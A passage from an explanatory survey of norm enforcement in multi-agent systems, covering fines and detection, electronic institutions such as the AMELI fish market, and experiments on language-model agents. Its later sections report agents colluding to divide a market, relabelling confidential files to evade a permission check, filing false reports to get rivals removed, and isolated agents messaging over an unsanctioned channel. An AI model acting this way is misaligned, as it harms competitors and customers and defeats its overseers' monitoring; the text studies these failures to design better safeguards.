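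Detecting violations costs money. Suppose the auction checks a random share of its sales for 4 euros each, and a check catches 90% of violators but also wrongly flags 10% of those who paid. With a 100-euro fine, the auction must check more than 37.5% of sales to deter violations, at about 1.50 euros per sale. Doubling the fine halves the number of checks needed and their cost. But honest florists still lose an expected 3.75 euros per sale, because half as many are fined by mistake but each pays twice as much. If the check wrongly flagged only 5%, this loss would fall to about 1.76 euros. An honest florist that earns less on a typical sale than its expected loss would do better to leave the auction.

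Fines also have limits. The auction can't collect more than the florist's deposit. Boella and colleagues also cite the legal reformer Cesare Beccaria, who argued that harsh penalties for small offences can increase the total number of violations, because they leave an offender little reason not to commit more.

If false accusations come from rivals, the operator can't reduce them by making fewer checks. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let competing language-model agents report one another, and any report removed its target. In two of three simulated environments, misaligned agents filed so many false reports that compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators. When compliant agents are almost as likely to be sanctioned as violators, even a very large sanction deters little.

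### Agents that reason about norms

The inequality assumes that the agent knows the rules and treats a fine as a price. López y López and colleagues describe the reasoning in more detail. An agent that knows a norm exists adopts it if four conditions hold: the norm is addressed to the agent, the agent has not already adopted it, an authority the agent recognises issued it, and the agent has reason to stay in the group. The agent has reason to stay if it can still achieve its important goals there.

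An agent that has adopted a norm can still choose to break it. When the norm applies, the agent works out which goals it would lose by complying and which it would lose by being punished. The researchers set out several ways to decide, including a "pressured" strategy under which the agent obeys only to avoid punishment.

| | Complying costs the agent no goals | Complying costs it some goals |
|---|---|---|
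| Punishment would cost it some goals | Comply | Comply if punishment would cost it more important goals |
| Punishment would cost it no goals | Violate | Violate |

Suppose the florist's agent needs the 300 euros for tomorrow's rose sale, a goal of importance 6, but not paying would get it suspended from the auction, where continued trading has importance 8. The agent would pay, because trading matters more to it. If the roses were for a wedding order of importance 9, it would default and give up its goal of trading at the auction. The model assumes that punishment always follows a violation, so an agent facing occasional inspections would have to weight the importance of 8 by the chance of getting caught. The strategy also makes the agent ignore rules it could obey without giving up any goal, unless a punishment threatens one of its goals. People are often less calculating, and Boella and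 colleagues list habit, self-respect and identification with a group among their reasons for following norms.

A violation can be justified, such as when two norms conflict or something happens that the rule's author did not foresee. If the florist learns on Tuesday that the tulips were stolen, paying for them may be worse than breaking the auction's rule. Designers can provide for some of these cases. López y López and colleagues write exceptions into the norm itself, while Yan and colleagues add a condition such as "not in an emergency" to the sanction rule. With the second method, the agent is not fined, but the system still records an unfulfilled obligation. The auction can use these records to see where its rule needs changing.

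### Explicit rules and rules in a prompt

Most of these designs build on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Dignum and Dignum (2025) explain in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that a BDI agent keeps separate records of its beliefs, its desires and its intentions, which are the desires it has committed to pursuing. One version, BOID, adds obligations and ranks all four in a fixed order. The agent is selfish if desires rank above obligations, and socially responsible if obligations rank above desires. In either case, a programmer can look up why the agent paid or defaulted.

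A language-model agent usually receives the norm as a sentence in its instructions, which saves a lot of work when the rule is vague. If it is told to pay "promptly unless there is a good reason not to", it can consider whether a bank strike is a good reason, whereas a BDI agent needs someone to define "promptly" and list the reasons. But the language-model agent has no list of adopted norms to inspect. Bădică and colleagues add that a fact or rule in a prompt affects only the current session, while a traditional rule base keeps its contents until somebody changes them. Dignum and Dignum suggest starting with a traditional agent and using a language model for specific parts of the job, so that the agent can check whether the model has produced the expected result.

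Whether such an agent or an automated inspector can be trusted with norms depends partly on how well its model notices violations. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of three models on 80 short stories about a family and ten house rules. GPT-4 agreed with human judges in 86% of cases, and did better on prohibitions (90%) than on obligations (82.5%). Its overall score was high even though it missed 51% of the violations, because violations made up only about a fifth of the cases and it raised a false alarm in only 4% of the others.

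If GPT-4 had checked every tulip sale with the same accuracy, p − q in the inequality would have been 0.49 − 0.04 = 0.45, and a 100-euro fine would have deterred a 30-euro violation. Llama 2, the weakest model, caught 19% of violations and wrongly flagged about 32% of the other cases. An auction that relied on it would have fined a larger share of honest florists than of defaulters, so a higher fine would have made honesty even less attractive.

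Newer models do better on familiar rules. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) asked five models eight questions about each of thirty stories on norms such as queueing and not littering. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL answered more than 96% correctly when they read the stories as text, though GPT-4o may have benefited from having written them. The models did worse when the same stories came as comic strips, and they struggled with complex norms, such as punishing bystanders for failing to punish an offender. Models still miss violations in less tidy settings. Ye and Steinhardt used GPT-5 mini to judge whether agents had broken rules against practices such as deceptive advertising. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81–89% of agents, and it flagged too few violations in every environment.

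Models can also be inconsistent about what a norm implies. Ozeki and colleagues found that even the best models they tested often gave conflicting answers about whether "obligatory" implies "permitted" and whether "not permitted" implies "not obligatory", although the two inferences are logically equivalent. Some of the apparent errors may reflect ordinary usage. One test item treats "you can choose to take care of your health" as following from "you must take care of your health", but in everyday English "can choose to" suggests that one may also choose not to.

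Unwritten rules are much harder for language models. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into simulated places such as a café, where six to ten agents follow a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. A red cross appears over any agent that breaks the norm. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, then carries its conclusion into new situations where the shortest route to its goals always involves a violation. Of the seven models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best reached its goals without breaking the norm in 55.3% of episodes. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned little from watching others comply or be sanctioned, and training hardly improved this.

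*Reading the Room* (2026) describes a similar failure in groups that reward only members who follow the local norms. Agents that relied on memory alone consistently failed to learn new norms, even with leading models. The researchers then tried a separate module that learns which acts the group accepts and applies that knowledge. BDI designers had used an explicit store of norms for this job.

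## How electronic institutions are specified and run

Norms can also be stored outside the agents, in the software through which they meet, called an electronic institution. The software checks each message before it takes effect, so an agent that ignores the rules still can't bid out of turn.

The idea of an electronic institution comes from economics. In 1990 Douglass North described institutions as the rules of the game in a society, including all the formal and informal constraints people devise to shape their dealings with each other. Sierra, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2004) argue in *Engineering Multi-agent Systems as Electronic Institutions* that designers of open systems should adopt institutions too, since human societies have long used them to regulate people with conflicting interests. Pablo Noriega had already done so in a 1997 doctoral thesis based on Spanish fish auctions.

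A harbour auction house is easy to copy in software because its rules are strict and most of its business is done by talking. The rules specify who may trade, how sellers present their fish, when a buyer may bid and what happens to a buyer who can't pay. They don't cover why a buyer wants hake or how the buyer chose a price.

Electronic institutions govern what agents say to each other and leave their internal decisions alone. In *Communicating Open Systems* (2012), d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues compare them to Herbert Simon's view of a market as an interface that lets traders exchange goods in an orderly way, whatever their internal reasoning. Each agent still decides which roles to seek, when to join, what to say and where to go next. Physical acts have to enter the institution as messages, but this is less restrictive than it sounds, since people can play chess by post and a raised hand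 counts as a bid in an auction room.

### Roles, scenes and the routes between them

A specification starts with the dialogical framework, which contains the roles, an ontology and the kinds of message that agents may send. The fish market's ontology has terms such as box, fish type, weight and price. The market's staff play internal roles, such as auctioneer and accountant, while outsiders play buyers and sellers. The designer can declare two roles incompatible, so that no agent both runs an auction and bids in it. Each message, or utterance, has a sender, a receiver, their roles, a time, some content and the act it performs. The auction needs only two acts. The auctioneer *informs* buyers of prices and sales, and buyers *commit* to bids.

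A scene is one kind of meeting, with its own roles and permitted dialogue. In *AMELI* (2004), Esteva, Rosell and colleagues define it formally as

s = ⟨R, CL, W, w₀, W_f, (WA_r), (WE_r), Θ, λ, min, Max⟩

where:

- R is the set of roles and CL is the language the agents use.
- W is the set of states the conversation can be in. It starts in w₀ and ends in one of the states in W_f.
- WA_r and WE_r are the states in which an agent with role r may enter and leave.
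- Θ is the set of permitted moves between states. The function λ labels each move with a time-out, or with a message pattern and any conditions on it.
- min and Max give the smallest and largest number of agents in each role.

The patterns use roles and variables instead of agents' names, so the designer can write the auction scene once for any buyers who join.

The performative structure is the network that connects the scenes. An agent that leaves a scene goes to a transition, a waiting point that leads to other scenes. At an "or" transition, the agent chooses where to go next. An "and" transition makes agents wait for each other, and can send one agent into several scenes at once. Each arc between a scene and a transition is open only to certain roles, under certain conditions. Some arcs open a new copy of a scene. In Esteva and colleagues' double auction example, a manager matches traders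 in a meeting room. When enough of them want to trade the same commodity, the manager opens a new trading room, where each trader becomes a buyer or a seller.

Norms carry obligations from one scene to another. Suppose the fish market sends its bills after the auction. In a slightly simplified version of Esteva and colleagues' notation, the duty to pay would be:

```
done(auction, sale(Buyer, Box, Price))
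  and not done(settlement, pay(Buyer, Box, Price))
  -> obliged(Buyer, pay(Buyer, Box, Price), settlement)
```

A sale in the auction scene creates an obligation to send a payment message in the settlement scene, and sending that message removes the obligation. The obligation consists of an agent, a message and a scene. It has no deadline, unlike the tulip auction, where the limit is 48 hours. To make buyers pay before they leave, a designer can put a condition on the arc that leads to the exit.

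### A buyer at the fish market

The fish market that d'Inverno and colleagues specify sells boxes of fish at falling prices, in a Dutch auction. Suppose a restaurant's agent, Alba, wants to buy hake there (the names and amounts are invented). Alba asks the institution for permission to act as a buyer, then joins the entry scene as a "guest", the role every newcomer holds until the institution has checked its credentials. In the registration scene, the buyer-administrator opens an account for Alba with 200 euros of credit.

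Alba then moves to the auction, which it can enter only before the first price is called and only if fewer than 100 buyers are already there. Meanwhile, the seller-administrator has weighed a 10-kilo box of hake (number 17) and set a starting price of 90 euros. The seller has set a reserve price of 60 euros, and the auctioneer must withdraw the box if the price falls to that level. The table lists every permitted move.

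| State | What happens | Condition | Next state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The auctioneer offers the box | None | Bidding | The institution records the price |
| Bidding | Nobody speaks for 200 milliseconds | None | Call price | The price falls by one step |
| Call price | The auctioneer offers the box again | Price above the reserve | Bidding | The institution records the price |
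| Call price | The auctioneer withdraws the box | Price at or below the reserve | End | No sale |
| Bidding | A buyer bids the current price | Credit below the price | Bidding | The institution discards the bid |
| Bidding | A buyer bids the current price | Credit at least equal to the price | Winner declaration | The institution records the buyer |
| Winner declaration | The auctioneer declares the sale | None | End | The institution charges the buyer and credits the auctioneer's fee |

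The pause is realistic, since Sierra and colleagues report that Mediterranean auction houses call about four prices a second. In this auction, the auctioneer opens at 90 euros and lowers the price by 5 euros each time no one bids. No one bids at 90 or 85, and Alba bids at 80.

The institution now compares Alba's message with the possible moves from the bidding state. It fills in each message pattern with the details already settled in the conversation, so the pattern for a bid becomes "some buyer commits to take box 17 for 80 euros". Only the buyer's name is missing, and Alba's message supplies it. Alba has enough credit, so the scene moves to its next state. The auctioneer then declares the sale and earns a 5% fee.

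| | Before the bid | After the bid | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the scene | Bidding | Winner declaration | End |
| Box and price | Box 17, 80 euros | Box 17, 80 euros | Box 17, 80 euros |
| Buyer | Unknown | Alba | Alba |
| Alba's credit | 200 euros | 200 euros | 120 euros |
| Auctioneer's fees so far | 30 euros | 30 euros | 34 euros |

If Alba had bid 75 euros while the price was still 80, its message would have matched none of the patterns. The institution would have returned an error and left everything as it is in the first column. It would also reject a bid that arrived just after Alba's, because only the auctioneer may speak once the scene reaches the winner declaration. This is regimentation, since an illegal bid has no effect on the auction.

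A buyer can send a correctly formed bid without enough credit to cover it. Suppose Bruno, another agent, has 50 euros and bids 80. In the simplified scene above, the institution discards the bid and waits for another. Under the full rules of the fish market, the auctioneer restarts the round at a higher price, and Bruno can't return until the accounting office has restored its credit. Bruno's bid interrupts the sale for everyone, which is a reason to punish the bid as well as discard it. The scene also leaves out the rule for ties. If several buyers bid at the same price, nobody gets the box and the auctioneer restarts at a higher price.

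After the auction, Alba reaches an "or" transition that leads to the accountant's office and to the exit. Only buyers with no purchases may use the arc to the exit, so Alba has to go to the accountant, who issues an invoice and releases the fish. When the supervisor closes the market, the auctioneer, the accountant and the two administrators leave through an "and" transition, which lets them through only after all four have arrived.

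In the scene above, the institution charges the buyer when the auctioneer declares the sale, but d'Inverno and colleagues also give a version that charges the buyer as soon as it bids. The difference matters if an agent can bid in two auctions at once, which their general model allows. Suppose Alba has 200 euros and bids 150 in each. If the institution charges only at the sale, both bids can pass the credit check, and Alba will be 100 euros overdrawn if both win. If it charges at the bid, the second bid fails, but the institution has to return the money whenever a bid doesn't lead to a sale. Their paper doesn't cover how to control such simultaneous activity.

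### ISLANDER and AMELI

A designer draws the scenes and the routes between them in ISLANDER, a graphical editor. ISLANDER checks the structure of the drawing, for example whether the protocols are specified correctly, and saves the result as an XML file. Before opening the institution to outsiders, the designer can test it with different populations of agents in a simulator, SIMDEI. Another tool, aBUILDER, generates the outline of an agent for a given role, and programmers add the decision-making. Programmers don't have to use aBUILDER, because outside agents can be written in any language and have any architecture.

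AMELI reads the XML file and runs the institution. It is itself a group of agents with four kinds of job:

- One institution manager admits agents and starts new scenes.
- A scene manager runs each scene that is in progress.
- A transition manager controls movement through each transition.
- A governor represents each outside agent and is the only part of AMELI to which that agent can speak.

When Alba bids, its governor passes the message to the scene manager. If the bid is valid, the scene manager updates the state and sends the bid to the auctioneer's governor, which delivers it. Alba's governor then reports success. If the bid is invalid, Alba learns why and the auctioneer never receives it. In a test run of the double auction, a buyer named BIGWire asked for 0 units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejected the message because it violated a condition in the specification.

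Governors also keep track of obligations. When a norm creates one, the governor stores it with a rule for recognising the message that would fulfil it, and deletes both once the agent has sent that message. An agent can ask its governor which obligations it still has, who else is in a scene and where it may go next. A programmer who writes a buyer for the fish market therefore doesn't need to build in the market's rules, though a buyer that knows them will waste fewer messages.

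AMELI contains nothing specific to fish or auctions, so the designer can change the rules by loading a new file instead of rewriting the program. Sierra and colleagues used the tools to build MASFIT, a system that connects software buyers to the existing computers of several auction houses. A company can bid in several ports at once without sending a representative to each, while people in the hall continue to bid as before. The researchers expected the extra competition to raise sellers' prices and the absence of intermediaries to save buyers money, but their paper has no figures on either. MASFIT shows that an electronic institution can work alongside a human one if software and human buyers receive the same information and have the same chance to bid.

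### A formal model of the whole institution

Earlier papers had defined the parts of an electronic institution, but d'Inverno and colleagues were the first to specify both its data and its operation in a single formal language. They chose Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, in which each operation relates the state of a system before an event to its state afterwards. Their 47 definitions range from a single message to the closing of a market.

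In the model, every electronic institution needs four languages: one for domain concepts, one for attributes such as credit, one for conditions and one for updates. The designer may choose any languages that serve these purposes. The model also has 15 operations. Agents call six, for example to request access, speak or leave, and the infrastructure calls the other nine, for example to end a pause or close a scene. Anyone who implements all 15 correctly should get an institution that behaves as specified, whether or not they use AMELI.

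The model also includes exact rules for when a specification is well formed. Within a scene, every state must be reachable from the start, and any agent that can enter must have a path to a state where it can leave. The researchers illustrate the second rule with a faulty auction whose designer gave the auctioneer no way to leave. ISLANDER checks some of these properties automatically, but a designer has to check others by hand. There was no automatic translation between ISLANDER's files and Z.

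The path check covers moves but not their conditions, so it would miss a mistake in the published auction. The auctioneer may declare a sale only if the price is at or below the reserve, but every new price must be above the reserve. A successful bid would therefore leave the scene stuck, as a single simulated sale would reveal. The condition is almost certainly a misprint, and the table of moves above omits it.

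The general procedure for handling messages also needs a small repair before it can run this auction. It first picks the move whose pattern fits the message, then tests that move's conditions. The moves for bids with and without enough credit have the same pattern, so the procedure can't choose between them. An implementation could solve this by testing the conditions before it picks a move.

Unlike AMELI, the 2012 model has no separate language for norms, so permissions and obligations exist only through the available moves and their conditions. Alba has to visit the accountant because the other arc is closed, but the institution keeps no record that Alba "must pay". The moves and conditions are enough to run the market, but the lack of a norm language makes it harder for an agent to work out its duties in advance, or for a designer to find conflicting rules. The researchers suggest adding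 explicit norms as an extension.

### Four generations of infrastructure

The programs that run electronic institutions have changed a good deal since Noriega's thesis. In *Infrastructures to Engineer Open Agent Environments by Means of Electronic Institutions* (2015), de Jonge, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues divide them into four generations. The first includes the early fish markets, which were expensive to build because each had its own hand-written software for coordinating the agents.

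ISLANDER and AMELI form the second generation, in which designers wrote specifications instead of programs. A single designer still had to fix the rules in advance. People could take part through a general-purpose screen, but they had to know the formal language agents used for messages.

In the third generation, an institution became a service that agents could start whenever they needed one. It ran inside the Agreement Technologies Environment, which also offered services for argumentation, trust and ontologies, bringing most of the programme's five areas into one system. In an application called ABC4MAS, a customer's order starts an auction among manufacturers, under rules written by people. The auctioneer, which is software, works out the best supply chain from the bids and translates it into the specification of a new institution for that order. AMELI then runs the institution until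 the goods are ready and checks that each firm finishes its task on time, while another service updates the firms' reputations.

The fourth and newest generation, PeerFlow, distributes an institution across a peer-to-peer network, so the failure of one machine need not stop it. When the institution needs a new governor or scene manager, the network picks a machine at random to run it. Users can design institutions in a web-based editor, which is simpler than ISLANDER but can express less, and another program generates web pages through which people can take part. The researchers used PeerFlow for music lessons, with scenes for activities such as uploading recordings and giving feedback, and for groups choosing museum images for an online exhibition. They judge that this generation has greatly reduced programming effort, but they give no measurements. PeerFlow covers less of agreement technologies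 than the third generation did, because it omits the services for argumentation, trust and ontologies.

### What the institution can't control

Suppose Alba's restaurant opens box 17 and finds that the hake has spoiled. If the designer didn't include a complaint in the settlement scene, Alba can't make one inside the institution. At the harbour, the buyer could talk to the accountant. The third and fourth generations let participants start new institutions while the wider system is running, but that doesn't help with a sale already made under the old rules. The model of d'Inverno and colleagues has no operations for changing a protocol or adding a scene during a run, although they see no obstacle to including such operations.

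Fixed protocols also limit how much the agents agree on. The agreement technologies programme aimed for programs to produce their own agreements, but in the fish market the agents settle only who buys the box and at what price, and the designer decides everything else. Some alternatives leave more to the agents. In protocols based on commitments, agents can create, change and cancel obligations through their messages, so Alba and the seller could call off the sale. Models such as OCeAN and ANTE also let agents take on new obligations while the system runs. In the Light Coordination Calculus, which was inspired by electronic institutions, agents send the protocol with their messages and can negotiate over it. According to d'Inverno and colleagues, an electronic institution could do something similar if it had operations for finding partners, negotiating the rules and starting the resulting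 institution.

The participants must also trust whoever runs the institution. Every message passes through a governor, and an agent knows only what its governor reports. Suppose Alba bids 80 euros in the fish market and the operator delays the bid by a quarter of a second. The price has dropped to 75 by then, so the bid no longer matches and the institution rejects it. A favoured buyer can now take the box for 75, and Alba can't distinguish the fraud from a slow connection. The operator could also profit from fake bids that push up prices, because it earns a percentage of each sale. D'Inverno and colleagues recommend the approach for auctions and electronic markets partly because it provides a trustworthy third party, but the software can't ensure that its owner is honest. Some kinds of cheating would be easier to prove if each agent signed its bids and an outside auditor could inspect the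 records.

A peer-to-peer network spreads this power without removing it. In PeerFlow, messages may pass through several machines on their way to the receiver. An agent on the route could intercept and alter them, so De Jonge and colleagues keep the participants' agents outside the network, connected only to their governors. A machine's owner could also intercept and alter the messages that pass through it.

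Even an honest operator knows only what passes through the institution. The record lists 10 kilos of hake because the seller-administrator entered that weight, and Alba's 200 euros of credit are worth something only if the restaurant has the money. D'Inverno and colleagues note that an institution's terms need a reliable connection to things in the world, but leave the details to future work.

Agents can also communicate outside the institution. Suppose the agents of three restaurants agree by private message that only Alba will bid for hake, that it will wait until the price reaches 65 euros, and that the restaurants will share the fish. Alba then pays 65 euros instead of 80, and the seller receives less, although every message in the auction is valid. The operator might become suspicious if hake kept selling at low prices, but it couldn't find the deal in its records. In August 2026 the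 evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. An electronic institution that checks every message it carries can still miss a channel like this. To block outside channels, its operator would need to control the computers the agents run on, which in an open system belong to the participants.

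## Outside enforcement compared with written instructions

An operator who wants language-model agents to follow a rule can write it into their instructions. Software that enforces the rule from outside is worth building only if it changes the agents' behaviour more than the written rule does, or if the operator can't control the instructions.

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for outside enforcement. They expect capable agents to disregard a written rule when it gets in the way of a goal, and warn that agents that behave well alone can still collude when they interact. They therefore want monitoring and sanctions that make compliance the best choice even for a selfish agent. In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on simulated markets.

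### Dividing a market

In quantity (Cournot) competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the total determines the price. The experiment had two firms and two products, A and B, and followed the design of a study by Lin and colleagues (2024). In that study, the price of each product was 100 dollars minus half the total quantity. Firm 1 could make A for 40 dollars a unit and B for 50, and Firm 2 had the opposite costs.

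At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63 dollars, and each firm earns 1,444 dollars a round. Under market division, each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper-to-make product and none of the other, which raises the price to 70 dollars and each firm's profit to 1,800. A firm that breaks this pattern by adding 20 units of its rival's product earns 2,000 dollars in that round and cuts the rival's profit to 1,200. But the rival can retaliate in later rounds, so keeping to the division may be more profitable over time.

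The firms' agents could not send each other messages. Each saw up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities and profits, kept notes on its plans, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six configurations, three with the same model in both firms and three with different models. They ran each configuration 15 times under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

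They scored each run by comparing it with the Nash equilibrium on two measures. Specialisation is the spread of a firm's output across the two products, and concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a product. A run's collusion tier goes from 0 (no excess over the equilibrium on either measure) to 4 (severe). With the figures above, complete market division raises concentration from 0.54 to 1, an excess of 86%, which is above the 80% threshold for severe collusion.

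### The governance graph

In the ungoverned regime, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second regime, called constitutional, each agent's instructions banned coordinating output, specialising in some products while leaving others to competitors, and cutting production to raise prices. The instructions also warned that decisions might be monitored, but nothing happened to a firm that broke these rules.

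The institutional regime used a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them, and the sanction or relief attached to each move. A program called the Oracle checks the published quantities for signs of collusion, such as high concentration, and opens a case when it finds them. Another program, the Controller, then moves the firm to a new state if the graph allows it and records the move in a permanent log. Unlike its forerunner AMELI, which blocked invalid messages, the Controller lets firms choose any quantities they can produce and applies any penalties afterwards.

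Suppose Firm 2 makes only product B from the start and earns 1,800 dollars a round. The timing is invented, but the rates come from the published rules.

| Round | Firm 2 makes | What the software does | Firm 2's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Only B | The Oracle gathers evidence | Active |
| 4 | Only B | The Oracle opens a case and the Controller issues a public warning | Warning |
| 6 | Only B | The Controller takes 35% of the round's profit, or 630 dollars | Fined |
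| 7–8 | A and B | The Oracle finds two clean rounds in a row, which earn a credit | Fined |
| 9 | A and B | The Controller accepts the credit in place of further fines | Credited |
| 11 | A and B | The probation period ends | Active |

After the fine, Firm 2 keeps 1,170 dollars, less than the 1,444 it would earn by competing. If it had continued to divide the market, the fine rate would have risen to 75% and then 100%, and the Controller could have suspended it from the market for several rounds. By the same reasoning as the compliance inequality, the lowest fine deters market division if it is imposed in more than 56% of rounds, and the highest if it is imposed in more than 20%. At the start of every round, each firm receives a notice of its own state, its rival's state and how to recover.

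### Results in the Cournot market

The governance graph lowered the average tier in all six configurations. If it had no effect, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 1 in 32.

| Average collusion tier | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast in both firms | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini in both firms | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in both firms | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
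| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| All runs | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Share of runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition made little difference on average, although results improved greatly for Grok-4 Fast and worsened greatly for GPT-5 Mini. Some collusion persisted under the governance graph, where every run still scored at least tier 1. The threat of sanctions was not enough by itself, since the Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

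Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to make a profit. Their experiment can't establish that the sanctions made the difference, because the regimes also gave the agents different information. Under the governance graph, a firm learned every round whether its conduct looked suspicious, and its notice included advice to diversify across products. Firms under the written prohibition got no feedback, and the text that banned specialising also included an instruction to maximise their own profit. Even at the Nash equilibrium each firm specialises to some extent, so an agent couldn't easily tell where the banned conduct began. A fourth regime that sent the notices but collected no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

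The researchers also tuned the governance graph by screening several versions for their effect on severe collusion and choosing one. They then collected fresh runs, which guards against reporting a chance result. But they used one fixed text for the prohibition, so the experiment compares a tuned graph with an untuned prohibition.

### Where written rules worked

A clear written rule can work very well. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave an agent at a company called Alpha a confidential file and a task that needed a specialist. A specialist at another company, Beta, was worth 10 points, but the file could go there only with approval, which reduced the value to 9, or after authorised removal of the sensitive parts. The value of Alpha's own specialist fell from 10 points to 2 across the experiment, to make breaking the rule more tempting. Four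 models went through 384 episodes under each of six arrangements.

| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Brief written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 |
| Software that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Software that checks the file's original permission | 0 |

All 22 violations under the label-checking software used the same loophole. The software let a file through if an agent relabelled it or changed its form so that it appeared free to share. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the violations. The detailed written rule closed the loophole by stating that relabelling or summarising a file does not lift the restriction, and agents under that rule never attempted a violation. The software that checked the original permission blocked attempts in 51 episodes, and in 44 of these the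 agent went on to finish the task legitimately.

X warns that this comparison does not isolate the effect of written language versus code, because the agents knew different things under each arrangement, and describes a planned experiment that varies these elements separately. The task also differs from the Cournot market in ways that favour a written rule. The agent can tell exactly which act breaks the rule, and it loses only one point by getting approval. In the market, the firm has to recognise a pattern over many rounds and give up about a fifth of its profit.

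Written instructions have had mixed results in markets where firms set prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the Nash equilibrium, almost down to cost. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), a written warning to DeepSeek-V3.1 agents lowered prices but left them above the equilibrium. Charging the agents for the expected damages brought prices close to the equilibrium, and adding a new competitor worked best.

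Fines had only a minor effect on collusion in a price-setting game in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where a language model acting as a "Warden" imposed them. The Warden's fines were typically a few per cent of total profit, whereas the Controller's began at 35% of a round's profit. The size of the fines may partly explain the difference in effect, though the two markets also worked differently.

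An open market would have trouble relying on written rules even if they worked as well as sanctions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that firms may have no incentive to tell their agents not to collude, and that a regulator may be unable to verify that firms have given this instruction.

### Agents that report each other

The Oracle could work from published quantities. When the offence is a misleading advertisement, somebody has to notice it, and a platform may ask its agents to report one another. Ye and Steinhardt studied such reporting in three simulated environments:

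- 16 to 64 marketing agents competed for the votes of simulated social media users.
- 16 to 64 chatbot services met in pairs, and simulated users voted for the better answer.
- 4 to 20 fishing agents shared a lake that began with 3,000 fish.

Each run lasted 15 rounds, and the agents' instructions included rules against conduct such as deceptive advertising or overfishing. Half the agents were compliant and half misaligned, and all used versions of Qwen3-Next-80B. The researchers made some misaligned agents by training the model on unrelated bad advice and insecure code. These agents broke the rules far more often than the compliant ones, although they were instructed to follow them. In other runs, the misaligned agents instead had instructions to win aggressively, or even to misuse the reporting system.

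The simplest mechanism removed any agent that was reported. It failed among the marketing agents and the chatbots because agents filed false reports. In the fishing environment, the specially trained agents mostly reported accurately, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch. The agents instructed to win aggressively did not, and false reports eliminated most of them within three rounds.

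The researchers then tried four alternatives. "Checked" has a small language model verify each report before the platform removes anyone. "Backfire" also removes the reporter if the report fails the check, which punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a lie. "RepVote" gives each agent a reputation for accurate reporting:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that passed the check, and f is the number that failed. When agents report another agent, the platform adds up the reporters' reputations and checks the reported agent only if the total reaches two thirds. A newcomer starts with a reputation of exactly two thirds, so its report alone is enough. An agent with three accurate and three false reports has a reputation of 5/9, so it would take reports from two such agents to trigger a check.

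"EscRepVote" makes each false report count for more than the one before. It replaces f with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets the severity. If k is 3, the same agent's reputation falls to 5/24, or 0.21, and it would take four such reports to trigger a check. Unlike Backfire, it never removes an agent for a false report, but gradually reduces the weight of that agent's reports toward zero.

The scores below measure how well each mechanism removed violators while sparing compliant agents. Random removal would score 1. The first three columns cover the specially trained agents, and the last gives the lowest score across all 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent.

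| Mechanism | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire did best in all three environments when agents had explicit instructions to misuse reporting, because the agents filed so many false reports that Backfire soon removed them. EscRepVote is the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of agents will join. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in eight it needed less checking than Checked.

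These scores show which agents the platform removed, but not whether the threat of removal made agents behave better. Evidence from a simpler game suggests that peer punishment may not deter language models as it does people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players contributed tokens to a common fund, and in one version they could pay to punish each other. When punishment was possible, people contributed about 12 more tokens in the last round, while language-model agents contributed slightly fewer.

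### Changing the institution or the model

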